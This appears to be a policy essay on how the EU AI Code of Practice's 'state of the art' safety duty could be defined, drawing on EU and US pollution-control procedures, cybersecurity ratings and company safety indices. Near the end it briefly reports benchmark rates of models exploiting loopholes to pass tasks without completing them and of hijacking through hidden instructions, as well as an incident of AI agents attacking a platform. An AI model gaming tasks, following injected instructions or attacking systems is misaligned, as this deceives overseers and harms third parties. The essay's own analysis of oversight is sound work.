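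The reply is strongest for the gravest risks. If the dangerous tasks concern biological weapons and the filter costs 2% of a training run, a signatory that uses the weaker technique will struggle to call its choice appropriate. For a lesser risk or a much more expensive filter, the recital probably only obliges the signatory to explain its choice. It can't turn Measure 5.1 into a general duty to use the best mitigation available.

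### Permitted departures

A firm rule about techniques could discourage companies from inventing better ones, so the Code allows signatories to depart from the usual practice in several ways. Under recital (f), if a provider can show that a different, more efficient method is equally safe or safer, others should recognise it as an advance in the state of the art. If a signatory found a way to bring the success rate down to 3% for $500,000 instead of $2 million, it could leave out the filter, because its method would now be part of the state of the art.

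The recital applies the same idea to precision. A crude filter might remove so many documents about viruses that the model became useless to vaccine researchers. The chairs mention biomedical research as an example of what a more targeted method should preserve, and they acknowledge that such methods take more effort to develop. A provider that kept the 3% result while preserving the medical knowledge would therefore improve the state of the art without lowering the success rate. But to benefit from the recital, the provider has to demonstrate equal safety, and two methods can rank differently on different tests.

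The security rules define more clearly what signatories may choose. A signatory first sets a goal naming the attackers it intends to keep out, which must include outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Appendix 4 then pairs each security objective with a measure. For example, to prevent unauthorised access to a stored model, a signatory encrypts it with at least 256-bit security and keeps the keys on a dedicated chip. A company whose systems are organised differently may use another measure if it achieves the same objective, but must explain the substitution in the Model Report it submits to the AI Office when it places a model on the market.

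This design avoids the problem with the Audio Home Recording Act, which Congress tied to one kind of machine. If researchers found a weakness in the dedicated chips, a signatory could replace them without waiting for an amendment, because the objective would stay the same. The chairs could have treated safety mitigations the same way, by making the training-data filter the default for certain dangerous skills and letting signatories use any equivalent. They listed examples instead, perhaps because security experts agree far more about encryption than AI researchers do about filters.

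Commitment 6, which contains the security rules, also has a large exemption. It doesn't cover a model that is less capable than one whose parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can already download. There is little point in protecting a model from thieves who can get a better one for free. But the exemption means that the security required of one company depends partly on which models other companies make available for download.

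### Models that resemble an older one

Appendix 2 reduces the work for a "similarly safe or safer model", because a provider would gain little by repeating every test on a slightly different version of an existing model. The provider compares the new model with a "safe reference model" and must meet several conditions for each risk concerned. It must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on short benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. The provider must also know of no other difference that could materially increase the risk.

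If the new model qualifies, the provider doesn't have to arrange independent external evaluations for that risk or give outside evaluators free access after release. If it qualifies for every risk, the provider is also exempt from the six-monthly Model Report updates. These exemptions cover only testing and reporting, so Measure 5.1 still applies to the new model.

The weakness is in which models can serve as a safe reference. A model can qualify either by going through the Code's full assessment and having its Model Report delivered to the AI Office, or by having been on the market before the chapter appeared in July 2025. An older model can qualify even if nobody tested it by the Code's methods, as long as the provider knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

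Suppose a developer's older model succeeded at 8% of the dangerous tasks. The developer releases a new model that is cheaper to run and also succeeds at 8%, but rivals have since adopted the filter and reached 1%. Under a best-technique duty, the filter should raise the standard for the new model. Appendix 2 instead compares the new model with the older one, which was on sale before most rivals had the filter. The AI Office could still object that 8% has become unacceptable, and the older model would then lose its status as a reference. The developer would have six months to find another reference model or do all the work it had skipped.

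### Records of why a company chose a technique

The rules leave so much to judgement that a signatory's written reasons matter a great deal. Measure 10.1 requires a signatory to keep track of its key decisions. It must also record why it chose any particular best practice, state-of-the-art technique or more innovative technique that it relies on to comply with the Code. The developer that picked the output monitor over the filter would need to explain that choice to the AI Office, and saving $1.5 million would not be a good explanation unless the developer could also explain why 7% was acceptable.

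The AI Office sees these reasons only if it asks for them, and the signatory may then gather them from different places. The AI Office receives the Model Report without asking, and the report must describe every safety mitigation, its limitations and how it fulfils Measure 5.1. An official who reads the report will therefore learn, for example, that the developer uses an output monitor, but may not learn that the developer considered and rejected a filter with better results unless she knows enough about the alternatives to ask.

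### Changes between the third draft and the final text

The chairs published three drafts of the Code before the final version, the third in March 2025. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) reports 427 submissions to the opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the Code, but the Commission did not publish the final text until 10 July.

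The final text is stricter about the framework. In the March draft, signatories committed to a framework describing how they would keep systemic risks "within acceptable levels". That commitment did not mention the state of the art, but the July version specified a "state-of-the-art" framework. A company that wrote its framework in 2025 and reused it unchanged each year could have met the March commitment more easily than the July one.

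The draft already called for state-of-the-art model evaluations in its commitment on risk analysis. In the final July version, the chairs moved the phrase into the individual measures and added "at least". They also renamed the "safe originator models" that signatories could take into account in their analysis to "safe reference models" (Appendix 2). The draft's general preamble contained nothing like recital (a)'s statement that appropriate measures will often require the state of the art. The final version is therefore clearer than that preamble about the level signatories should normally expect to meet, although the chairs put the statement in a recital, the least binding part of the text.

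Recital (f) grew out of one of the drafting principles in the chairs' explanation of their work. In March, they wanted providers to "compete in and advance" the state of the art, and thought that equally safe but "less burdensome" methods deserved recognition and support for wider adoption. In July, the principle moved into the text that companies sign, with small changes in wording. The recital refers to greater "efficiency" and says that such methods merit "consideration" for wider adoption. It drops the mention of competition and adds the passage on methods that keep a model's beneficial abilities.

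By March, the chairs had also dropped the idea of key performance indicators and told readers not to expect any in the final Code. They sharpened the reporting commitments instead. Indicators would have given officials fixed measures to check, though these might have become outdated. Without them, officials must rely more on phrases such as "at least state-of-the-art" and on the companies' own reports.

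### Legal force and signatories

Signing the Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way for providers to demonstrate compliance with the Act. The Commission also promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than other methods would give them. However, the chairs stated in the third draft that following the Code would not be "conclusive evidence" of compliance, and Article 55 reserves the presumption of conformity for harmonised standards. The Commission could therefore accept that a company had followed the Code and still find that it had failed to mitigate a systemic risk.

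The Commission lists 21 companies as signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The list is longer than the 5 to 15 providers the chairs had in mind because the chapters on transparency and copyright also apply to ordinary general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter has no practical effect on a signatory that makes only ordinary models until that company builds something more advanced.

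xAI signed the Safety and Security chapter alone. As far as systemic risk is concerned, its position is the same as OpenAI's, and it has to find other ways to show that it complies with the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta is not on the list. If it places a model with systemic risk on the EU market, it has to satisfy the Commission by alternative adequate means.

A company that has not signed the Code is still subject to Article 55, so it must test its models with tools that reflect the state of the art. It has not agreed to use state-of-the-art methods for risk modelling or estimation, and it has not recognised recital (a). It could in theory persuade the Commission that a quite different system was adequate, but officials will probably compare that system with the Code, since they have already declared the Code adequate and know what signatories do under it. A non-signatory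 might therefore be held to much the same standard while having less say in how signatories and the AI Office interpret it.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If an older model needs the training-data filter, its developer has until then to retrain it, find another adequate mitigation or take it off the EU market.

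## How the best technique is identified in pollution control and cybersecurity

The EU's Code for AI models requires state-of-the-art methods but, as Eder, Oueslati and colleagues pointed out, contains no procedure for working out which methods qualify. Air pollution regulators have dealt with this problem for decades. Some compare measurements from many plants, while others examine the cost of each possible technique at a single plant. Cybersecurity experts have much less to measure, so they rely more on professional opinion.

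### The Seville process

The EU identifies the best available techniques for controlling pollution through the Seville process, named after the city where participants meet. EU-BRITE, a European Commission bureau until recently called the European IPPC Bureau, runs the process. For each industry, it leads a technical working group of experts from member states, companies, environmental organisations and the Commission. The group produces a reference document (BREF) that describes the techniques in use and how well they perform. One chapter, the "BAT conclusions", becomes a binding decision. The resulting standards cover more than 52,000 industrial and farming installations, according to EU-BRITE's *Science at the heart of EU Policy*.

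The European Commission's guidance of 2012 gives a timetable for revising a reference document.

| Step | What happens | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Call for wishes | Members propose changes and give reasons | 2 |
| Kick-off meeting | The group agrees what data to collect and in what form | 3 |
| Data collection | Members send in plant data and descriptions of techniques | 6 |
| First draft | The bureau writes a draft with proposed conclusions | 4–6 |
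| Comments | Members respond to the draft | 2–3 |
| Final meeting | The group tries to agree on the conclusions | 3–5 |
| Final draft | The bureau revises the text and members check the changes | 4 |

These steps together take 24 to 29 months, or up to 39 if the bureau needs a second draft. The revision for large combustion plants, which include coal-fired power stations, took much longer. It began in March 2011, according to *Best Available Techniques (BAT) Reference Document for Large Combustion Plants* (Lecomte, Ferrería de la Fuente and colleagues, 2017). The Commission adopted the conclusions in July 2017, more than six years later.

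Most of the data comes from questionnaires about individual plants. An operator reports what its plant emits, which techniques it uses and whether it was running normally at the time. Averages across several plants are usually not enough, because they don't show which technique produced which result. The bureau checks the answers and ignores questionnaires with too many gaps or errors.

The group then describes each candidate technique under ten headings, including its cost, its side effects on the environment, the kinds of plant that cannot use it and examples of plants that do. According to EU-BRITE's *FAQs*, people outside the group can request a template to suggest a candidate, but the bureau does not certify techniques and the process is not meant for advertising products. A single plant anywhere in the world can provide enough evidence for a technique, although the group must then look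 closely at whether the rest of the industry could use it. Techniques not yet used on an industrial scale go into a separate chapter.

Next, the group turns the measurements into a range of emission levels. The bottom is normally the best result any plant achieved with one of the chosen techniques. If the group excludes that plant, the reference document must include the reason. The top reflects the spread of results among plants using those techniques.

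Suppose the group accepts two techniques for the same pollutant. Plants with the first emit between 60 and 90 units, and plants with the second emit between 110 and 140. The range would run from 60 to 140, so a plant could comply by using the weaker technique. If the group decided that only the first technique was good enough, the top of the range would drop to 90.

No formula determines which technique is best, and Lecomte and colleagues acknowledge that expert judgement played "a key role" at every stage. Where they had no cost data, they looked at existing plants to judge whether a technique was economically viable.

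The group aims for consensus but can finish without it. Members who disagree can have their view recorded under the name of their country or organisation if they submit supporting technical or economic data in time. A forum representing the same interests then gives an opinion on the document. Finally, a committee of member states votes on the conclusions and the Commission adopts them.

### Nitrogen oxides from coal plants

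Nitrogen oxides form when coal burns, and they help create the fine particles that cause heart and lung disease. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/1442* (2017) lists five options for reducing nitrogen oxides at coal plants. An operator can optimise the combustion, change it in other ways (for example with special burners), or inject ammonia into the hot gas to turn the nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. The fourth option, selective catalytic reduction (SCR), adds a catalyst to the ammonia method and removes more of the pollutant. The fifth is a combined technique that also removes sulphur oxides. The operator may use one or several of these, or anything else that protects the environment at least as well.

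The decision then gives the emission ranges, in milligrams per cubic metre of exhaust gas. For boilers that burn powdered hard coal and have a heat input of at least 300 megawatts, the yearly average is 65–150 at existing plants and 65–85 at new ones. Similar existing boilers that burn lignite, a lower-grade coal, may emit up to 175. Plants must also meet separate daily ranges. The yearly ranges do not apply to existing plants that run for less than 1,500 hours a year.

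An operator could lower the concentration without removing any pollutant, simply by mixing air into the exhaust. The Commission prevents this by converting every measurement to the same oxygen content, which is 6% for solid fuels:

converted concentration = measured concentration × (21 − 6) / (21 − measured oxygen %)

The 21 is the approximate percentage of oxygen in air. Suppose a plant measures 120 milligrams at 9% oxygen. The converted figure is 120 × 15/12 = 150, the top of the range for existing hard-coal plants. If the operator adds air until the oxygen reaches 11%, the measured concentration falls to 100, but the converted figure is still 100 × 15/10 = 150.

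A power station has to comply with these ranges because the authority that issues its permit must set limits that keep its emissions within them during normal operation. According to Out-Law, a legal news service, the authority may allow higher emissions only if the plant's location, local environmental conditions or technical characteristics would make compliance disproportionately expensive.

The authority must also choose a limit within the range. Myllyvirta (2015) observes in *Smoke & Mirrors*, a report for Greenpeace, that national regulators usually choose the top of it. An existing plant that can reach 150 without a catalyst then has no legal reason to buy one, even though SCR is on the list and works better. The EU revised the underlying directive in 2024, partly to change this. Authorities must now consider the whole range and whether a plant could meet the strictest achievable level,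 according to the European Environmental Bureau's *Proposals for an EU BREF Process fit for the 2050 goals* (2024).

### Complaints about who supplies the data

Greenpeace objected to the April 2015 draft of the combustion conclusions. Myllyvirta compared the draft with what existing plants already emitted. It would have allowed large existing hard-coal plants to emit 150 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per cubic metre on a yearly average. He estimated from reported yearly emissions that the best European plants emitted only 50–80. China already required existing plants to stay below 100, measured hourly, which is stricter than a yearly average. He concluded that the draft could hardly reflect the best available techniques. The final decision kept the figure of 150 for hard coal and lowered the figure for lignite only slightly, from 180 to 175.

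Greenpeace blamed the composition of the working group. Smith's *Draft EU air quality rules weaker than China's* reports Greenpeace's count that 137 of the 352 members formally represented industry and another 46 were business employees in government delegations. Together they made up just over half of the group. Britain's delegation of nine included employees of the power companies RWE, EDF and E.ON. *Energy Files*, from Greenpeace's own news site, Unearthed, concedes that industry employees are included partly because they have the technical knowledge the work requires. It also quotes a Friends of the Earth campaigner who said an industry representative had been surprised at how easy it was to join through the British delegation.

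The head count doesn't prove that industry got its way. The bottom of the final range, 65, is close to what the best European plants achieved, so the group evidently took them into account. Greenpeace mainly disputed the top of the range. To set it, the group had to judge what older plants could reasonably achieve and afford, and the owners of those plants had most of the evidence. Lecomte and colleagues list the major contributors of information as 15 member states, 12 industry associations and one environmental organisation.

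That organisation was the European Environmental Bureau, a federation of environmental groups. It complains that the process depends too much on operators' willingness to fill in questionnaires. In 2018 the Commission told member states that public servants must lead their delegations, but the federation found that several countries still included people from the regulated industries. It also objects to ranges whose upper limit is at least three times the lower. The range for sulphur dioxide from large existing boilers that burn powdered coal is an extreme case, at 10–130.

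The federation wants regulators to use the emission reports that operators already must submit every year. Operators would still take the measurements, but they could no longer decide which plants to tell the working group about. The federation also wants the group to hear more from equipment makers, who know what their products can do but may hesitate to contradict their customers, so it suggests letting them speak in meetings without the operators present.

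Companies do not always want weak limits. Myllyvirta describes documents in which E.ON complained to the British regulator about rival power companies. E.ON had already invested in pollution control at its own plant and thought rivals were gaining an unfair advantage by dropping similar investments. A developer that had paid for the training-data filter might make the same complaint about a rival that hadn't.

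German industry's main complaints are about time and cost. The Federation of German Industries (BDI) estimates on its *Seville Process* page that a reference document typically takes five years and considerable effort from everyone involved, and says the resulting requirements can be expensive, particularly for small and medium-sized companies. BDI supports uniform EU standards but wants the process significantly improved. The environmental groups also want it to go faster. They calculate that an average of 12.2 years pass between the date of the plant data and the date when plants must apply the conclusions.

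### The American rule of the best 12%

For hazardous pollutants such as mercury, the US Clean Air Act replaces some of this negotiation with a formula. The EPA divides plants into categories and, in each, averages the emissions of the best-performing 12% of the existing plants on which it has emissions data. If a category has fewer than 30 plants, it averages the best five. Every existing plant in the category must do at least as well as that average, and a new plant must match the best-controlled similar plant.

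If a category has 50 plants, the best 12% are six plants. If those six emit 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 10 grams of a pollutant per tonne of product, their average of 5 grams becomes the minimum standard for existing plants. Only four of the 50 already meet it, because two of the best six and all of the other 44 emit more than 5 grams. A new plant would have to emit no more than 2 grams.

Now suppose the category has only 20 plants and the best five emit 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 grams. The standard for existing plants would be the average of those five, or 4 grams. If the category had only those five plants, the standard would still be 4 grams, but that would be the industry average. The rule can't separate the best performers from the rest in such a small group, which would be a problem for an industry as concentrated as advanced AI.

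The EPA ignores cost when setting this minimum and considers it only when deciding whether to require more. In the EU, by contrast, a working group could set a higher upper end if it thought 5 grams was too expensive for most of the industry.

The accuracy of these calculations depends on the accuracy of the measurements. The European Environmental Bureau notes that the EPA generally uses tests in which inspectors or contractors sample a plant's exhaust in three one-hour runs. The Bureau recommends similar tests for the EU, where the data tends to be several years old. The EPA can also order a company to carry out tests, so it relies less on companies' voluntary cooperation.

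However, three hours may not be typical of a whole year. A plant that averages 5 grams might emit 3 on the day of the test and 8 a month later. The EPA therefore makes a statistical allowance for variation when it turns test results into a limit. The limit can be well above the average, and companies and environmental groups can argue about the size of the allowance, much as they do about the top of a European range.

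The rule also reflects only what companies already do. If no plant in a category has installed pollution controls, the best 12% may be those that happen to use cleaner raw materials. The EPA then has to work out for itself whether a stricter standard is achievable.

### The "top-down" choice for a single plant

Another part of the Clean Air Act applies to large new plants, and to major changes at existing ones, in areas where the air meets national standards. They must use the "best available control technology" for pollutants such as nitrogen oxides. The authority that issues the permit, often a state agency, decides case by case what this means. EPA guidance recommends a "top-down" method with five steps:

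1. List every available control technique that might work.
2. Remove those that are technically infeasible at this plant.
3. Rank the rest by how much pollution they remove.
4. Starting with the most effective, examine the costs and the effects on energy use and the environment.
5. Choose the most effective technique that step 4 has not ruled out.

Suppose a company wants to build a plant that would emit 1,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year without controls. It lists four control techniques but eliminates one at step 2 because that technique has worked only in a laboratory. The table shows the other three.

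| Technique | Tons removed per year | Yearly cost | Cost per ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 900 | $4.5 million | $5,000 |
| Ammonia injection without a catalyst | 500 | $1 million | $2,000 |
| Special burners | 400 | $0.4 million | $1,000 |

The authority looks at selective catalytic reduction (SCR) first. If similar plants have recently paid up to $6,000 per ton of pollutant removed, then SCR's cost of $5,000 per ton is no reason to reject it. As long as SCR has no serious side effects, the authority requires it and doesn't need to consider the cheaper techniques.

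The company could reply that SCR removes 400 more tons than ammonia injection and costs $3.5 million more, so each extra ton costs $8,750. Both calculations are correct. The first gives the average cost per ton of the whole reduction, and the second gives the cost per extra ton of choosing SCR instead of ammonia injection. The authority has to decide how much weight to give each.

Because the analysis starts with the most effective technique, the company has to explain why it shouldn't use it. If the authority started with the burners, it would have to justify each improvement itself.

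The company normally prepares the analysis, so it can influence the result. If it estimated the yearly cost of SCR at $6.3 million, the cost per ton would rise to $7,000, and the authority might accept ammonia injection instead. Officials can check such estimates against an EPA database of earlier permit decisions or ask equipment makers for prices. But the EPA has set no single national limit on cost per ton, so two states may reach different decisions about similar plants.

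### Rating cybersecurity measures

Security experts have no measure equivalent to a pollutant's concentration in milligrams per cubic metre. A company that has detected no break-ins may be well protected, may never have been attacked, or may have failed to notice an attack.

In its guideline on the state of the art, the German association TeleTrusT rates each measure on how widely experts recognise it and how well it has proved itself in practice. Together, the two ratings place the measure on one of the three Kalkar levels: science and research (low on both), the state of the art (in between), or the generally accepted rules (high on both).

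Multi-factor authentication, for example, requires a second proof of identity in addition to a password, such as a code from a phone. Almost all experts recommend it and many organisations use it, so it would probably rate high on both scales. That would make it a generally accepted rule, so a company under a state-of-the-art duty might need a newer version, such as a hardware key that doesn't work on a fake login page.

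Neither scale measures how many attacks a technique stops, so popular but ineffective measures can score well. For years, many experts told organisations to make staff change their passwords every few months, and many organisations did. In 2017 NIST, the American standards institute, advised against routine changes because they lead people to choose weaker passwords. Before then, the practice would have scored well for recognition, and assessors could easily have mistaken its long use for proof that it worked.

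The people who rate the techniques may also have an interest in the result. TeleTrusT's members include companies that sell security products, which know the technology well but benefit when customers have to buy more of it. In the Seville process, the bias tends to be toward weaker requirements, because most of the industry representatives speak for companies that would have to pay for the technology.

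### What each procedure needs

The procedures differ in how much they depend on a common measure of performance, enough comparable firms, and data that the firms do not control.

| Procedure | Common measure | Comparable firms | Data outside the firms' control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seville process | Needed for emission ranges | Several plants per technique, though one can be enough | Limited, since operators fill in the questionnaires |
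| Best 12% or best five | Essential, because the EPA has to rank the plants | Many more than five | Tests that the EPA orders |
| Top-down choice | Tons removed and cost per ton | Not essential, though earlier permits help | Earlier permits and equipment makers' prices |
| TeleTrusT rating | None | Enough users to build up a record | Opinions of experts who neither sell nor use the measure |

A common measure matters most, because without one a regulator can't tell whether a firm is performing better than its rivals or just differently. Creating one takes work. Even for a gas that instruments can detect directly, the Commission had to specify the oxygen content and averaging period and define normal operation before two plants' figures could be compared.

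A shortage of comparable firms is easier to overcome, because the top-down method compares techniques instead of companies and so works even for a single plant. But it then relies heavily on predictions of what each technique would cost and achieve at that plant, and the applicant usually makes those predictions.

No procedure fully removes firms' control over the data. Even when the EPA orders a test, the company knows about it in advance and can make sure the equipment works well that day. Regulators can partly compensate by asking people with opposing interests to check the figures. An equipment maker has a reason to point out that a technique is cheaper than a power company claims, and so does a competitor that has already installed it.

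## Who can say what the best AI safety practice is

For industrial pollution, EU-BRITE collects performance data from a whole industry, compares the techniques and writes up the best ones. No organisation does this for AI, though several could do part of the work. Those that know most about the techniques tend to be AI companies or to depend on them, while independent organisations mostly see what the companies choose to publish.

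### Public bodies and the industry's own forum

The AI Office has the strongest legal position. Companies that follow the Code send the office their Model Reports, so it can compare how companies handle the same danger. The AI Act also gives the office a scientific panel of independent experts, who can warn it about systemic risks and help develop evaluation methods. But neither the office nor the panel is required to rank techniques, and the Code leaves open whether data filtering or output monitoring works better.

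European standards bodies could settle such questions with more legal authority, through harmonised standards, but they work much more slowly than developers replace their models. In a letter on a state AI bill, which appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce praises established standards organisations for bringing together thousands of experts "over many years".

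Government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute test models themselves, so they don't have to rely entirely on a company's own results. Their tests are the nearest equivalent to the EPA's exhaust tests, although the EPA can order a test and the British institute needs the company's agreement. In the United States, two members of Congress released a draft bill in June 2026 that would have a Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop best practices and voluntary standards, and license private organisations to audit developers. Those organisations would do most of the inspection.

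AI companies have their own association, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They understand their techniques better than any official does, but they would have to pay for whatever they declared to be best practice. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that companies risk breaking antitrust law if they share technical safety information directly with each other, and thinks they need a go-between, either the government or a private governance body.

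### Ratings of the companies

Outside raters have tried to compare companies without waiting for a regulator. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine of them. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, used public documents and a questionnaire to gather evidence on 37 indicators, from tests for dangerous capabilities to whistleblowing policies. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas. Each expert graded only some areas and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades on the American university scale, where an A+ is 4.3, a C is 2 and an F is 0.

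| Company | Score | Grade | Returned the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No |

The four lowest-ranked companies are the four that did not return the questionnaire. They may have worse safety practices or may just disclose less about them, and the institute admits it is hard to tell which. It also has to assume that the companies' official reports are true.

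The index is an even less certain guide to which techniques work. Its indicators include military work, whistleblower protection and whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. These may be good reasons to trust one company more than another, but Anthropic's score of 2.66 doesn't show whether a training-data filter works. Another indicator is whether the company has signed the EU's Code, so an official who used the index to decide what the Code requires would be using partly circular reasoning.

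Raters who depend on published information may also have less of it to use. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford and other American universities score companies on what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney at 14. Changes in the criteria and the list of companies may explain part of the fall.

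Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, avoids the disclosure problem by testing the models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes the start-up's results on 17 benchmarks. One measures how often a model exploits a loophole to score well without completing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash did it 62.8% of the time. Another measures how often attackers can take control of a model by hiding instructions in the material it reads. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attackers taking control 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, compared with 94.3% for an Nvidia model.

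These figures are closer to the milligrams per cubic metre that pollution regulators use, because every model takes the same test. They also show that no company is best at everything, since Google had the most resistant model on one test and a very poor one on the other. A regulator would need a separate ranking for each hazard, as the EPA has for each pollutant when it ranks plants. It would still have to find out why the best model did well. For this reason, the Seville working groups ask each plant which techniques it uses, but an outside tester usually can't get that information.

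The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also noticed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if their models came close to certain danger limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. Because "best practice" in the Code depends on what providers accept, a practice that the leading companies all abandon can lose that status without any official deciding that it was unnecessary. The Code partly protects against this for pauses, since signatories may not go ahead with a model whose risk is unacceptable, but it has no similar safeguard for a particular mitigation such as the filter.

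### Asking experts

A regulator that doesn't trust the companies' practice could ask specialists instead. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts before the Code existed. The experts said whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and discrimination. They also chose their preferred combinations of up to ten measures. Eight measures did well on both questions. The table gives the lowest and highest levels of agreement across the four risks.

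| Measure | Experts who agreed that it would work |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% |
| Outside audits of the model before release | 62–87% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Outside review of the company's testing | 63–83% |
| Risk committees, internal audit and similar structures | 59–79% |
| Limits set by a third party that trigger a halt | 51–78% |
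| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 51–84% |

Seven of the eight concern how companies assess risks, share information or govern themselves. The eighth is the filtering of inputs and outputs, which is the output monitor from the earlier example. Careful selection of training data, which includes the training-data filter, was among the 27 measures but not among these eight. A regulator who treated the survey as a ranking of techniques would therefore prefer the monitor to the filter.

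That would misuse the survey. The experts said whether they agreed that a measure would reduce a risk, not by how much. If 84% of experts think a monitor helps, they may all expect only a small improvement, while a filter that divides experts might reduce the risk by seven-eighths. The experts also answered on the assumption that the law would require each measure, companies would carry it out well and competent regulators would supervise it. Wide agreement among specialists can also be wrong, as the earlier example of routine password changes shows.

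The choice of panel also affects the result. Academics made up 40.8% of the panel and people from non-profits 39.5%, but only 7.9%, or six people, worked in industry. A panel drawn mostly from companies might have been less enthusiastic about outside audits, and might have known more about what goes wrong when filtering training data for a very large model. Uuk, the lead author, works at the Future of Life Institute, so the survey and the company index are not entirely independent sources of opinion.

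The survey is more useful on feasibility. For every measure, at least 91% of the experts thought it was technically possible. This is some evidence against a company's claim that an outside audit is impossible. But the experts were not asked to weigh the audit's cost, and in pollution law "available" depends on cost as well as technical feasibility.

### Too few companies for the American formula

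The American best-12% rule for hazardous air pollutants avoids expert opinion, but it needs more companies than the 5 to 15 that the Code's chairs expected. Twelve per cent of 15 companies is 1.8, and 12% of five is less than one. For small categories, the EPA uses the best five instead, which could be anywhere from a third of the AI field to all of it.

Suppose ten providers run the same test and their models succeed at 1, 4, 5, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9, 10 and 12% of the dangerous tasks. The limit then depends heavily on how many providers the regulator counts.

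| Companies counted | Average, used as the limit | Companies that already comply |
|---|---|---|
| Best one (12%, rounded down) | 1% | 1 |
| Best two (12%, rounded up) | 2.5% | 1 |
| Best five | 5% | 3 |
| All ten | 7.3% | 4 |

A rounding rule changes the limit here from 1% to 2.5%, though it would hardly matter for 200 power stations. The limit also depends on which companies stay in the market. If the best company stopped selling in the EU, the best five would be at 4, 5, 7, 8 and 8%, and the limit would rise from 5% to 6.4%, although nobody's technology had become worse. In a larger industry, another firm with similar results would probably take its place.

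The EPA's stricter rule for new plants, which requires them to match the best similar plant, would also cause problems if applied to AI. The rule is sensible when a plant lasts for decades and most plants are old, but AI developers keep releasing new models. If each model counted as a new plant, nearly every release would have to match the single best company, and the more lenient limit for existing plants would hardly ever apply.

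That company would in effect write the law for its competitors. It might use the power well, but it would also profit whenever it adopted a technique that cost it little and its competitors a lot. If it owned the rights to the filter, the regulator's decision would force its competitors to buy a licence or invent a substitute. The opposite danger arises when the regulator bases the limit on all five companies in a field of five. If all of them leave their models at 8%, the limit is 8%, and a group that small could easily agree to do nothing.

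Secrecy is also harder to preserve in AI. A reference document that describes a technique used at forty plants reveals little about any one of them. If a regulator published an average of 2.5% for two AI companies, the company at 1% could work out that the other was at 4%. Publishing the technique behind the best result would reveal how the leading company trains its models. The regulator could withhold the details, but the other companies would then have to meet a limit without being able to check that anyone had achieved it.

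A small industry also has few outsiders who can judge it. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, reports that the investigation used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's systems, which OpenAI provided free. METR did the work with a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. The case shows that examining a leading company independently can be expensive and that the company may be the only practical source of the necessary tools, though it doesn't show that METR's findings were biased.

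A regulator can avoid some of these difficulties by comparing techniques rather than companies, as American permit authorities do with the top-down method. It would test a model with and without the filter and examine the cost, which it could do however many companies there were. But someone would have to build both models, and only a few companies can do that at full scale.

### California and "industry-consensus best practices"

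California, where several of the leading AI companies are based, has mostly let them define best practice. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, Public.Law).

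Nobody is responsible for deciding when the industry has reached a consensus. Industry consensus resembles the generally accepted rules of technology, the lowest level on the Kalkar scale, but it is narrower because it depends on the opinion of the industry rather than of engineers in general. If consensus means that every company agrees, one developer that wants to save $2 million can prevent the filter from qualifying. Even if it means a large majority, the companies could avoid the duty by not agreeing on anything.

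The duty is also only to describe an approach, so a developer could write that it reviews common practices every year and adopts those that suit its models. But if the developer makes a specific promise, it has to keep it. A developer that says in its framework that it filters its training data breaks the law if it doesn't, whereas a rival that also doesn't filter but never said it would has broken no promise. California therefore enforces the companies' own promises, which gives cautious companies a reason to promise less.

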